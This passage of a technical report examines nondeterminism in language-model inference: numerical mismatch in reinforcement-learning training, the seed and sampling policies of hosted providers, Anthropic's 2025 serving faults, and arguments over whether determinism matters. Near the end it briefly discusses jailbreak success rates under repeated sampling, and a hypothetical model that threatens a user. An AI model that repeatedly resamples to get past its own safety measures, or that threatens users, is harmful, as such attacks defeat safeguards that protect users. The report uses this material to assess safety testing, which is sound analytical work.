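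The drawback of FP16 is its much smaller range. It can't hold numbers above about 65,500, and very small gradients, the quantities that determine each update, round to zero. Standard software deals with this by multiplying the gradients by a large number during the calculation and dividing by it afterwards.

Switching from bfloat16 to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. To test the effect on training, the researchers selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could solve in some attempts but not others. A sound training method should eventually reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems. In bfloat16, uncorrected training peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, accuracy reached 99% with no loss of speed. FP16 also improved training on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter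 mixture-of-experts model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that their training runs on Qwen3 base models collapsed in FP16 much as they had in bfloat16. Reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed both the mismatch and the collapse. If the mismatch were only a fixed rounding error, smaller updates would not have reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training can push the weights into regions where rounding differences have larger effects, though they haven't shown this directly.

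They use answer length as a warning sign. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. Their upper bound on the error in the update grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times as large. They therefore start halving the learning rate some time after this jump, which kept training stable on both models they tested.

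The two groups used different models and training methods, which may explain why their results differ. FP16 is still worth trying because switching to it is easy, but a developer can't assume it will prevent a collapse.

### Correcting for the mismatch statistically

Developers can also leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its importance ratio. If the generator was twice as likely as the trainer to produce a token, that token's contribution is halved.

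Using the exact ratio removes the bias from each token's contribution, but a few very large ratios can dominate the update. For the mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues measured, the theoretical bound on the error was more than twenty times higher with exact correction than with none. Developers therefore limit the ratio. Truncation caps it, so with a cap of 2, a token whose ratio is 5 gets a weight of 2. Masking drops that token. Both methods reintroduce some bias. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncating each token's ratio, which several open-source frameworks, including verl, SkyRL and OpenRLHF, now support.

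Experiments have given conflicting results about which correction keeps training stable. In the FP16 study's bfloat16 runs, truncating each token's ratio only delayed the collapse. Masking whole answers kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and peaked at 95% on the problems where FP16 reached 99%. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, however, truncation was the only correction that prevented a collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* combined token-level truncation with rejecting whole answers that had a large total mismatch, and came close to the results of exact matching. But it notes that without an exactly matched run for comparison, developers mostly have to find the right thresholds by trial and error.

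Yu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the model's confidence. They write the ratio as

ρ = p + (1 − p) e^ε

Here p is the trainer's probability for the token, and ε is the disagreement between the two programs, measured in log-odds. If e^ε is 3, the ratio is 2 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 99%. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about, even when the programs disagree just as much about the others. Yu and colleagues' method lowers the cap as p rises. On each of three mixture-of-experts models, it had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks among the methods they tested.

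Correction usually adds less overhead than exact matching. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass to compute the ratios adds about 25% to the computation for training, excluding generation. In Jiang's ordinary SkyRL run, training took 499 seconds of each step, so an extra 25% would be about 125 seconds. Exact matching added 309 seconds. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different set-ups.

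However, correction optimises the model for the trainer's arithmetic, while users get answers from an inference engine. The FP16 study calls this the deployment gap. Correction alone can't close it, and exact matching closes it only if the developer also serves the model with the matched kernels.

### Large training runs and practice at the labs

Large runs are usually also off-policy because developers let the generator keep working with slightly old weights. If the trainer waited for every answer before updating the weights, the slowest answer would hold up the whole system, which Chen and colleagues say wastes too much computing power at scale. They allowed a lag of up to 16 steps in two of their own experiments. Even perfectly matched kernels can't bring the KL divergence to zero when the weights differ.

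LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) shows that exact matching was still far from large-scale use in August 2026. Miles, a training system built on slime, supported exact matching only for the Qwen 3 family. The Miles demonstration on GLM-5.2 used 64 GPUs, and the generator's weights lagged the trainer's by 1.7 steps on average. For mixture-of-experts models, Miles can record which experts the generator used and make the trainer use the same ones. This removes a major source of large errors but does not make the two match bit for bit.

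Many developers also train in bfloat16 but generate answers in an 8-bit format to save time. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that this mismatch gets worse as mixture-of-experts models get larger, and that using the 8-bit format for both training and generation removed the part of the mismatch caused by quantization.

A developer who accepts some lag between the weights that generate responses and the weights being trained still has reason to reduce numerical mismatch. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that the usual token-by-token update approximates the real objective well only when both the mismatch and the lag are small.

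Most public information about practice comes from developers of open models and tools. DeepSeek built the batch-invariant kernels in DeepSeek-V4 partly to address this mismatch. The Qwen team reports using importance sampling and replaying expert choices in its experiments. According to its project page, the slime framework has been validated for training models for release, including the GLM family. SGLang's developers claim in its documentation that more than ten leading companies and frontier labs in the US and China use it for post-training, but they don't name these users, who may not use its deterministic mode. None of these sources establishes whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google match their generators and trainers exactly, correct for the difference, or do both.

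## What hosted model providers promise

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not guarantee that repeating a request will produce the same answer. OpenAI and Google let customers set a seed, which makes repeated answers more alike. Anthropic offers no seed, and customers can no longer lower the temperature on its current models.

### OpenAI's seed and fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI added a seed parameter to Chat Completions, then its main interface for developers. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) says that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint all match. The fingerprint identifies the configuration behind the model, and OpenAI expected it to change a few times a year. The company attributed the remaining differences to the "inherent non-determinism of our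 models", but the batching experiments described earlier suggest that the serving software is a more likely cause.

OpenAI's own demonstration shows how loose "mostly" was. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with seed 123 and temperature 0. All five answers had the same fingerprint, but only two had the same text. The five answers were closer in meaning than five generated without a seed, but the unseeded answers also used a temperature of 0.7, so the comparison can't show how much the seed contributed.

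Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and describes the feature more cautiously. According to Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. Microsoft also warns that responses are generally less deterministic when the limit on answer length is higher, as the compounding formula predicts. Outputs differ even in Microsoft's 50-token example. With seed 42, GPT-4o generated the same story about the origin of the universe twice, but its third response diverged in the third sentence.

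Sources conflict on whether OpenAI has deprecated the seed. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that Chat Completions marked the seed as deprecated and that Responses, the newer interface, had no seed. But in May 2026, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* still described the seed as a beta feature and did not label it deprecated, though it labeled several other settings that way. A month later, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommended the seed for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. The seed still reduced variation in trendig's October test on GPT-4.1 mini.

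The seed apparently still works in Chat Completions, for models that support it, but OpenAI no longer seems to be developing the feature. OpenAI has archived its 2023 guide and recommends Responses for new projects. Developers can use the seed for tests today, but building a product that depends on it would be unwise.

### Anthropic's removal of sampling settings

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for sending requests to Claude, lists no seed parameter. Customers could set the temperature to 0 until April 2026, although Anthropic warned that even at that setting the results "will not be fully deterministic". Claude Opus 4.7 removed that option. The rule Anthropic introduced with that model disallows any temperature other than 1, any top_p below 0.99 and any top_k.

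The last two settings limit which tokens the software can draw. Top_k keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top_p keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Either could replace temperature 0, because a top_k of 1 or a tiny top_p leaves only the most probable token. The values of top_p that Anthropic still accepts hardly restrict the draw. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, the three most likely actions add up to 98.1%, so a top_p of 0.99 keeps even "deny", which has a probability of 1.9%.

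The restriction applies to the current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit all three settings and warns that some values return an error. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four breaking changes since Opus 5, and none of them restores the settings. The settings can also cause errors on Haiku 5.5, the model for high-volume work that Anthropic launched in October, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the same limits for customers who buy through Amazon's cloud. Some older models, such as Sonnet 4.6, still accept a lower temperature.

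Customers of current Claude models therefore have neither of the usual ways to remove randomness from sampling. Even if Anthropic installed batch-invariant kernels, it would also have to let customers set a seed before they could reliably reproduce an answer.

OpenRouter customers may not notice the change, because the gateway silently ignores the three settings on Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. It similarly accepted a temperature for GPT-5.5 that had no effect. Returning an error is more useful to the developer than ignoring the setting. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who did get errors asked for a replacement for temperature 0 and complained that Anthropic had made the change without a notice period.

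### Google's seed, and a stronger promise from Cohere

Google lets Gemini customers set a seed and a temperature. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises a "best effort" to return the same response to repeated requests with the same seed, but says deterministic output isn't guaranteed. Changing the model or a setting such as the temperature can change the response even with the same seed.

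Cohere, a smaller provider, makes a stronger promise. Its *predictable outputs* states that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, although updates to the model may invalidate the seed. The example asks for one random word, which is an easy test. Customers who want to rely on the promise should test it on answers of realistic length.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

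Anthropic promises in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. Variation from batching doesn't break that promise as long as it doesn't make answers worse on average. The postmortem describes three faults that did make answers worse.

| Fault | Models affected | Active in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
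| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty selection of the top tokens | Haiku 3.5 | August 25 to September 4 |
| Faulty selection of the top tokens | Opus 3 (probable) | August 25 to September 12 |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

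A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips caused the corruption. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors.

Differences in numerical precision partly caused the faulty token selection. Claude computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler that prepared its code for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits. The operations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the top token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 after seeing tokens go missing at temperature 0. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely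 wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

As a result, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The behaviour also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic began to investigate in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault started, and opened a public incident, *Model output quality* (2025), in the first week of September. Anthropic explains that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. This variation delayed the diagnosis, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much, and feedback varies for many reasons besides nondeterminism, such as differences between users and tasks.

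Anthropic faced other obstacles too. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

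InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn criticizing an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one component at a time. A unit test could give the selection step a fixed list of scores and check that it keeps the highest one at every batch size. Variation in Claude's finished answers would not affect this test. But the compiler bug also depended on which operations ran before and after, so an isolated test might have missed it.

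### What a customer can still do

Customers can pin a model version by requesting it under a dated name, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. This should prevent a new release from replacing the model without notice, but the servers that run it can still change. The 2025 faults changed Sonnet 4's answers for customers who had changed nothing. Pinned versions also expire. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire the dated version of Sonnet 4.5.

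Pinning does even less for people who use a model through a finished product. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a later wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in its coding tool and related products. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly.

The full request and response are evidence that a customer should keep, and a regulator may also want to see them. The record should state settings that the customer would otherwise leave at their defaults. For instance, a request that doesn't specify reasoning effort runs at "high" on Opus 5 and "medium" on Opus 5.5. OpenAI can return the fingerprint, the service tier that handled the request and, where the model supports it, the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each token. An investigator can later use the log-probabilities to check whether a disputed word was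 nearly tied with another candidate.

Storing a conversation doesn't make its answers reproducible, and rerunning a stored Claude conversation is subject to conditions. Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the customer sends back with later messages. Anthropic ties these blocks to the account that produced them. If an outside auditor replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the interface drops the blocks and the model answers with less information than it had in the original run. If someone has edited the instructions or a message, a request that includes thinking blocks from later in the conversation fails by default.

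To guarantee identical text, a customer can store each answer and return it whenever the same request recurs, which also saves the price of a new answer. But the stored answer is whatever the model happened to produce first. If the model gives opposite rulings on a legal question from run to run, the customer sees only the stored one. A request with one changed word counts as new, and the customer has to decide when stored answers should expire. The prompt caching that providers sell doesn't guarantee identical text, because the model still generates a new answer each time.

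Where the answer may vary but must rarely be wrong, the customer can send the same request many times and count the failures. If n independent draws contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. After 300 draws without a failure, the customer can therefore put the rate below about 1%. On Opus 5.5, 300 requests with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including reasoning, cost $13.20, or half that at Anthropic's price for batch processing. OpenAI's Chat Completions can return several answers to a single request, but these come from the same moment and perhaps the same machine, so they may miss variation that appears at other times.

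The estimate applies only to that prompt and that period, and it doesn't identify which future answer will be wrong. It can also miss rare faults. In mid-August 2025, a test of 300 requests to Sonnet 4 would have included only two or three misrouted ones on average.

Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware gives the most control. The operator decides when the weights and software change, sets the temperature and seed, and can turn on the deterministic modes in vLLM or SGLang. Renting the same model from a hosting company doesn't provide this control, since most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found affected open-weight models. Leaving hosted services also means giving up proprietary models and becoming responsible for finding faults like Anthropic's.

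## The case for calling it a defect and the case against

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't promise identical answers to the same prompt, so they break no promise when an answer changes. People who call the variation a defect think providers should promise more. Others think keeping a stronger promise would cost too much or solve the wrong problem.

Horace He opens his essay for Thinking Machines Lab by calling reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress". He accepts that sampling makes ChatGPT answer the same question differently each time, but objects to the variation that remains at temperature 0. In his conclusion, he calls putting up with this variation "defeatism" and says that "a little bit of work" is enough to understand the causes and even remove them.

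### Answers that depend on other customers

A customer controls the prompt and the settings. Other people's requests are part of neither, so they should not affect the answer, but they do because they change the batch size. Most people would object if a bank's software approved a loan at noon and refused an identical application at midnight because the server was less busy.

The bank's software can be defended on the grounds that two tokens were nearly tied and rounding decided between them. Traffic changes the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding, but the order on a quiet server is no more correct than the order on a busy one. Neither answer is therefore a corrupted version of the other. With repeatable kernels, rounding would still decide the close cases, but the same way every time.

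So the argument is a sound case for treating identical requests equally. But deterministic answers wouldn't necessarily be better, and two applications that differ by one irrelevant word could still get different decisions.

### Faults that are hard to see

Gond and colleagues note that repeatable inference helps developers isolate bugs that appear only with particular batches. In a hypothetical example, ordinary serving noise changes 20% of answers between two runs, and a faulty update by itself would change 1%. An engineer who reruns 1,000 requests should see about 200 changed answers without the fault and 208 with it. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 13, so this difference would not reveal the fault. If inference were repeatable, the engineer would expect no changes without the fault and about ten with it, which would be easy to notice.

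This works only if the update wasn't meant to change the arithmetic. A new kernel that adds numbers in a different order will also change some answers, without being faulty. Still, many updates don't touch the kernels, and the problem has occurred in practice. In 2025, Anthropic had trouble telling early complaints from normal variation.

The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that variation can also expose mistakes. A user who gets a different wrong answer each time may realise something is wrong, while a mistake that never changes can pass for normal behaviour. The essay adds that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety measures, is less useful to an attacker if it works only sometimes.

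Users notice varying mistakes only if they ask more than once, and anyone who does that can get the same warning by trying several seeds. Unreliability also offers little protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works a tenth of the time takes ten attempts on average, which a patient attacker can easily make. The essay doesn't oppose deterministic inference, and calls reproducibility essential for research, business use and regulatory oversight.

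### Repeatable results in science

One argument for calling nondeterminism a defect is that scientists can't check a result they can't repeat. Joshi and colleagues reply that scientists study random systems all the time. Training a model from scratch, for example, gives a different model each time, so researchers run several trials and report the average and the spread. They need the success rate to be repeatable, not the exact text.

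That argument holds for claims about averages, but it doesn't help with a claim about one particular output. Suppose a paper reports that a model threatened a user, and a second laboratory sends the same prompt 100 times without seeing a threat. The threat may be rare, or the first laboratory may have made a mistake, and the second can't tell which. Joshi and colleagues accept this point, since they list forensic analysis and scientific auditing among the uses for which exact replay is "non-negotiable".

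A hundred runs that are identical by design amount to only one observation. They show that the laboratory reported its result accurately, but not that the result would hold if the wording or hardware changed.

### A cause that engineers can remove

Batch-invariant kernels can remove much of the variation, so a provider that keeps it is choosing to, and customers can reasonably ask why.

Gond and colleagues point out that most GPU kernels are not batch-invariant, so an operator who wants determinism has to maintain a second set of kernels while hardware and model designs are changing quickly. Even without the effect of batching, prefix caching and differences between GPUs can still make outputs vary, and existing deterministic modes failed some of Qin and colleagues' tests on Gemma3-4B.

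The provider can remove the cause of nondeterminism, so leaving it in place is a choice. Whether it is a bad choice depends on how much performance would be lost by removing the cause and on who benefits.

### A guarantee that few people need

Gond and colleagues call batch-invariant inference a "fixed tax paid by every request". They assume that most requests don't need it. Someone asking for dinner ideas gains nothing from a guarantee that the same request will produce the same ideas tomorrow, but would have to pay more or wait longer because the kernels are slower.

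They expect only a small fraction of real traffic to need determinism, but they don't measure that fraction, and their tests assume shares from 2% to 100%. Current demand would be a poor measure of that need, because few customers of hosted models know that repeatable answers are possible, and none of the three largest providers guarantees them.

The overhead of deterministic inference is also changing. Thinking Machines Lab measured 62% extra time, which few providers would impose on every user. If the overhead were as small as DeepSeek reports for its own kernels, there would be little reason to object to determinism. The performance argument against it currently holds for operators without well-tuned kernels, but it could stop holding as the overhead changes.

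### Different routes to a correct result

Sklar (2026) concludes in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* that a program's result has to be exact but the way of reaching it doesn't. Sklar, who works on software infrastructure, once considered unpredictable output a fundamental objection to writing software with AI, because precise systems seemed to need precise building blocks. Sklar now reasons that programmers have always solved the same problem in different languages and with different tools, and nobody minds as long as the program works.

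This argument is persuasive for code, because a developer can test the result. If two runs produce different programs and both pass a thorough set of tests, the difference hardly matters. The argument is much less persuasive where no such test exists. For example, the models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme studied gave opposite rulings on the same legal questions, and an expert could fault neither ruling.

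Sklar also accepts that some operations must work the same way every time, and recommends having AI write deterministic tools for agents to call in those cases. This removes variation from the operation but not from the decision to perform it. A refund tool may always transfer the amount requested, but the model still chooses the amount and whether to call the tool. Qi and colleagues found that the arrangement of the batch can occasionally change such a choice.

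### Vague prompts

In the May 2026 essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Vando uses two thought experiments to challenge the common claim that people can trust a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, because it is deterministic. In the first, a compiler chooses at random which of the processor's registers will hold each value. It produces a different file every time, but every file does what the source code specifies, so the compiler is just as useful. In the second, a language model always gives the same output for the same prompt, and developers still have to review its code.

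Vando argues that programming languages have semantics and prompts don't. The 892-page Java specification defines what a Java program must do. If a program behaves differently, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix. No document defines what code must result from "make the checkout page faster", so many different programs would satisfy the request. In *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, alpaylan similarly attributes the main difficulty to the gaps that natural language leaves for the model to fill.

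A related complaint is that repeatable inference doesn't guarantee similar outputs for two prompts that differ only by a comma. A compiler that wrote completely different code whenever someone added a space would be almost useless, even though it was deterministic.

Vando is right that determinism doesn't make a model trustworthy, but the essay goes too far in calling determinism "completely irrelevant", because run-to-run variation makes sensitivity to wording harder to measure. Suppose a model answers "approve" in 80% of runs and "refuse" in 20%. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A developer who changes one word and gets a different answer can't tell whether the word mattered without running both versions many times. With repeatable inference at temperature 0, one run of each is enough to show that the new wording changed the output, though not that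 it would do so in other prompts.

Vando demonstrates a deterministic model by running Llama 3.1 8B on a hosted service, twice at temperature 0 and twice with a seed. The two runs at each setting gave the same one-sentence story. Vando acknowledges that these settings don't guarantee repeatability, and two short runs would rarely reveal nondeterminism.

### *Stochastic CHAOS* on evaluation and emergent abilities

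Joshi and colleagues go further than the other critics and argue that deterministic inference does harm. They say that a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that a system that shows only one answer per prompt hides the rest. They make four claims and present experiments for each.

Some of the paper's numbers are not measurements. The paper marks one of its main graphs as a placeholder, describes the values in its table on reasoning as simulated, and refers to "our simulations" in the caption of its table on safety. So the results are better read as illustrations of the argument than as evidence for it.

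Their first claim is that deterministic evaluation rewards memorisation. They cite GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018 that models had nearly mastered within about two years, often by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. To look for similar weaknesses, they rewrote the questions from four GLUE tasks in three ways that kept the right answers the same, then gave the original and rewritten questions to 17 models. In deterministic mode, each model gave one greedy answer. In stochastic mode, it gave ten answers at temperature 0.7, and the most common one counted as its answer.

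They divided each model's average accuracy on the rewritten questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means that rewording did not lower accuracy. GPT-4o scored between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy answers and between 0.87 and 0.93 with voting. Most other models also scored higher with voting, but Vicuna-7B did slightly better with greedy answers on one task.

The experiment compares one answer with a vote among ten, so the benefit may come from voting. A higher ratio could also mean that accuracy on the original questions fell. No model was trained on either kind of evaluation, so the experiment can't show that one of them encourages memorisation.

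The second claim is that greedy decoding suppresses "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Joshi and colleagues showed models four or eight examples, then had them label the sentiment of online reviews and comments and detect sarcasm. For most models, voting among 16 samples was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than a single greedy answer. The gain was smaller for the strong Llama-3 70B, at most about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

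Greedy decoding can do worse than sampling because it picks the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 40% and leads to the wrong label, while two others have 30% each and lead to the right one. Greedy decoding is always wrong, but 60% of samples are right, and a majority vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time. But voting favors whichever label is more common, so if only 40% of samples were right, the same vote would be right 27% of the time.

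In another experiment, models summarised news articles while following instructions about length, content and style. With one greedy summary, Llama-3 met all the requirements 48% of the time. When the researchers generated eight summaries and kept the best, the rate rose to 64%. For Mixtral-8×22B it rose from 49% to 68%, and for the small Phi-2 from 30% to 35%. But the researchers chose the best summary using the same scores they used to measure success, including one based on a human-written reference summary. The results show that a good summary was among the eight, but a real user has no reference summary to help find it.

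Neither experiment traces how an ability appears as models get larger, which is what a claim about emergence would need.

### *Stochastic CHAOS* on reasoning and safety

The third claim is that greedy decoding reduces many possible lines of reasoning to a single fragile one. The researchers tested this on two sets of school mathematics problems and on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. They grouped similar steps from up to 32 sampled answers into a graph of the routes a model might take, and looked for "collapsed failures", where the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was right.

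In the simulated table, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model gets 67% of questions right with a greedy answer, and at least one of 16 samples is right on 82%. The figures are 62% and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 64% and 72% for Mixtral-8×7B.

Counting a question as solved if any sample is right is a very generous rule. Someone answering a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin 16 times would be right at least once more than 99.99% of the time. Work by Wang and colleagues on self-consistency, which Joshi and colleagues cite, supports the general point better. This method samples several solutions to a mathematics problem and takes the most common answer, which improves accuracy substantially without requiring the right answer in advance.

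The fourth claim, about safety testing, is the strongest. Small risks add up over repeated samples. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, 16 samples will include at least one harmful answer about 15% of the time. If the greedy answer is safe, a test that checks only that answer will miss this risk. This follows from arithmetic alone, and it matters in practice because users can regenerate an answer as often as they like.

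The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded with one greedy answer and the percentage that succeeded at least once in eight samples, according to the paper's simulations.

| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 45 | 26 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13 | 40 | 27 |
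| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 32 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3 | 28 | 25 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy tests miss more of the risk in more capable models. This is true as a share of the total, since greedy testing misses 20% of successful attacks on Phi-2 and 89% on DeepSeek. But across the last five models, the missed risk stays nearly the same in percentage points while the total risk falls by half. The share rises because greedy failures become rarer, not because the missed risk grows.

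### What the experiments compare

Whether a model samples its answers and whether its kernels are repeatable are separate choices, which give four combinations.

| | Ordinary kernels | Repeatable kernels |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Can change when rounding tips a near-tie | Is the same every time |
| Many sampled answers with recorded seeds | Vary, and a replay may differ | Vary, and anyone with the same set-up can replay them |

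All of Joshi and colleagues' experiments compare greedy decoding with sampling, while Horace He's essay compares repeatable kernels with non-repeatable ones. The experiments are therefore evidence against relying on a single greedy answer, but they are not evidence against repeatable kernels. With repeatable kernels, a team could take 16 samples with 16 recorded seeds, get all the variety that Joshi and colleagues want, and still reproduce every answer.

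The confusion starts with how Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism. They say it requires decoding without sampling, and they describe greedy decoding as the kind of deterministic inference that batch-invariant kernels are for. But SGLang had added seeded, repeatable sampling in September 2025, four months before their paper appeared.

Ordinary kernels would not solve the problem of finding rare harmful answers, because serving noise mostly affects near-ties and would rarely turn up an answer that the model is unlikely to give. To find such answers, a tester has to turn up the temperature and take many samples. Repeatable kernels make those samples more useful, because a developer can reproduce a harmful answer from the seed the tester sends.

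Joshi and colleagues' recommendations mostly allow for this. They want evaluations to use fixed seeds, and they accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression testing and some reinforcement learning. They object to making determinism the default, and they have a point about how people might use it. A company that switches on a deterministic mode, tries each attack once at temperature 0 and gets the same safe answer every time may feel more confident than it should.

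### Determinism on request

Gond and colleagues propose letting developers choose determinism for each request. In LLM-42, they do this with a flag that is off by default. They can turn it on for evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, while other traffic runs as usual. Joshi and colleagues also recommend offering both modes as explicit options, so the two groups largely agree on policy.

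Offering repeatable answers only to those who need them costs less than providing them for every request. Suppose repeatable answers cost 60% more and 5% of requests need them. Making every answer repeatable would raise the total bill by 60%, while limiting the guarantee to that 5% would raise it by 3%. A provider could charge those customers the difference, and would then learn how many people value the guarantee. In practice, the two kinds of request are not perfectly separated. When 2% of requests in Gond and colleagues' test asked for determinism, the median response time across all requests rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds.

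Gond and colleagues also argue that creative work benefits from randomness, and cite *Stochastic CHAOS* for the claim that determinism can be harmful. Neither is a good reason to leave the determinism flag off, since a new seed for each request provides the same variety. A better reason is that turning the flag on reduces performance.

One objection to an optional deterministic mode is that providers may neglect it. OpenAI's seed parameter was still in beta in May 2026, two and a half years after its launch, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode was still in beta that November. Features that few customers use tend to get less testing, and each new model or GPU can break a deterministic mode.

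Customers may also find out too late that they needed determinism. A bank might not think to request it for an ordinary loan decision, then face a complaint a year later. If the original answer came from the ordinary kernels, rerunning the request with deterministic ones may give a different answer. A stored copy of the original would prove what the model wrote, but the bank couldn't reliably regenerate it to investigate.

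Separate modes can also hide faults. If a company tests its product with repeatable kernels but serves customers with ordinary ones, a bug in the ordinary kernels may never show up in the tests. LLM-42 has an advantage here because all requests use the same fast kernels and the verifier checks their output. An operator could track the number of rejected checks on a fixed workload and treat a sudden jump as a possible sign of a fault. The workload should be fixed because the number varies a lot between workloads. With every request deterministic, one test had 3,351 rejected checks across 4,096 requests and another had none.

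### Facts, costs and the word "bug"

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a philosophy preprint, suggests that the randomness left over in supposedly deterministic systems may have contributed to recent advances, since noise can be useful in other systems. This defends the numerical noise itself, which *Stochastic CHAOS* never tests. A direct test would run the same prompts with the same seeds on ordinary and repeatable kernels and compare the scores. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In Patodiya's and Verma's tests, prefix caching changed a large share of answers with little net effect on accuracy, and several reinforcement learning runs went better without the mismatch.

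How much traffic needs repeatable answers is also a factual question, and so is how often rewording a prompt changes the result compared with rerunning it unchanged. Both will vary between products, and a company can measure them for its own.

Horace He and Gond et al. agree on what causes the variation and that engineers can remove it. They disagree on whether every request should be slowed down to do so. Faster deterministic kernels would narrow that disagreement, even if neither side changed its principles.

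The disagreement over the word "bug" is partly about different sources of nondeterminism. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, says of nondeterminism in language models: "This isn't a bug; it's a feature." It describes models that are nondeterministic "by design", which fits sampling. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* is about rounding. It gives a one-line test of whether multiplying a matrix all at once gives exactly the same results as multiplying it row by row. Both descriptions can be right, because nobody designed the rounding differences to make answers more varied.

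In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that people tolerate errors in statistical systems such as weather forecasts, but expect AI in a consumer product to be deterministic like ordinary software. By that standard, unexplained variation at temperature 0 looks like a bug to the user, even if the engineers expected it.

Engineers more often use "defect" to mean a departure from what a system is supposed to do, so whether nondeterminism is a defect depends on what the provider has promised. If two consecutive requests with the same seed returned different outputs, that would be a defect at Cohere, which promises identical tokens, but not at Google, which promises only a best effort.

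## Choosing a standard for each use

Since none of the three largest providers guarantees repeatable answers, customers have to decide how much repeatability they need before they can ask for it or build it themselves. The right standard depends mainly on how the answers will be used. Variation does little harm if a person or a program checks each answer before anyone relies on it, but it matters more when someone compares two answers or computes a statistic from thousands of them.

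### Conversation, creative work and code

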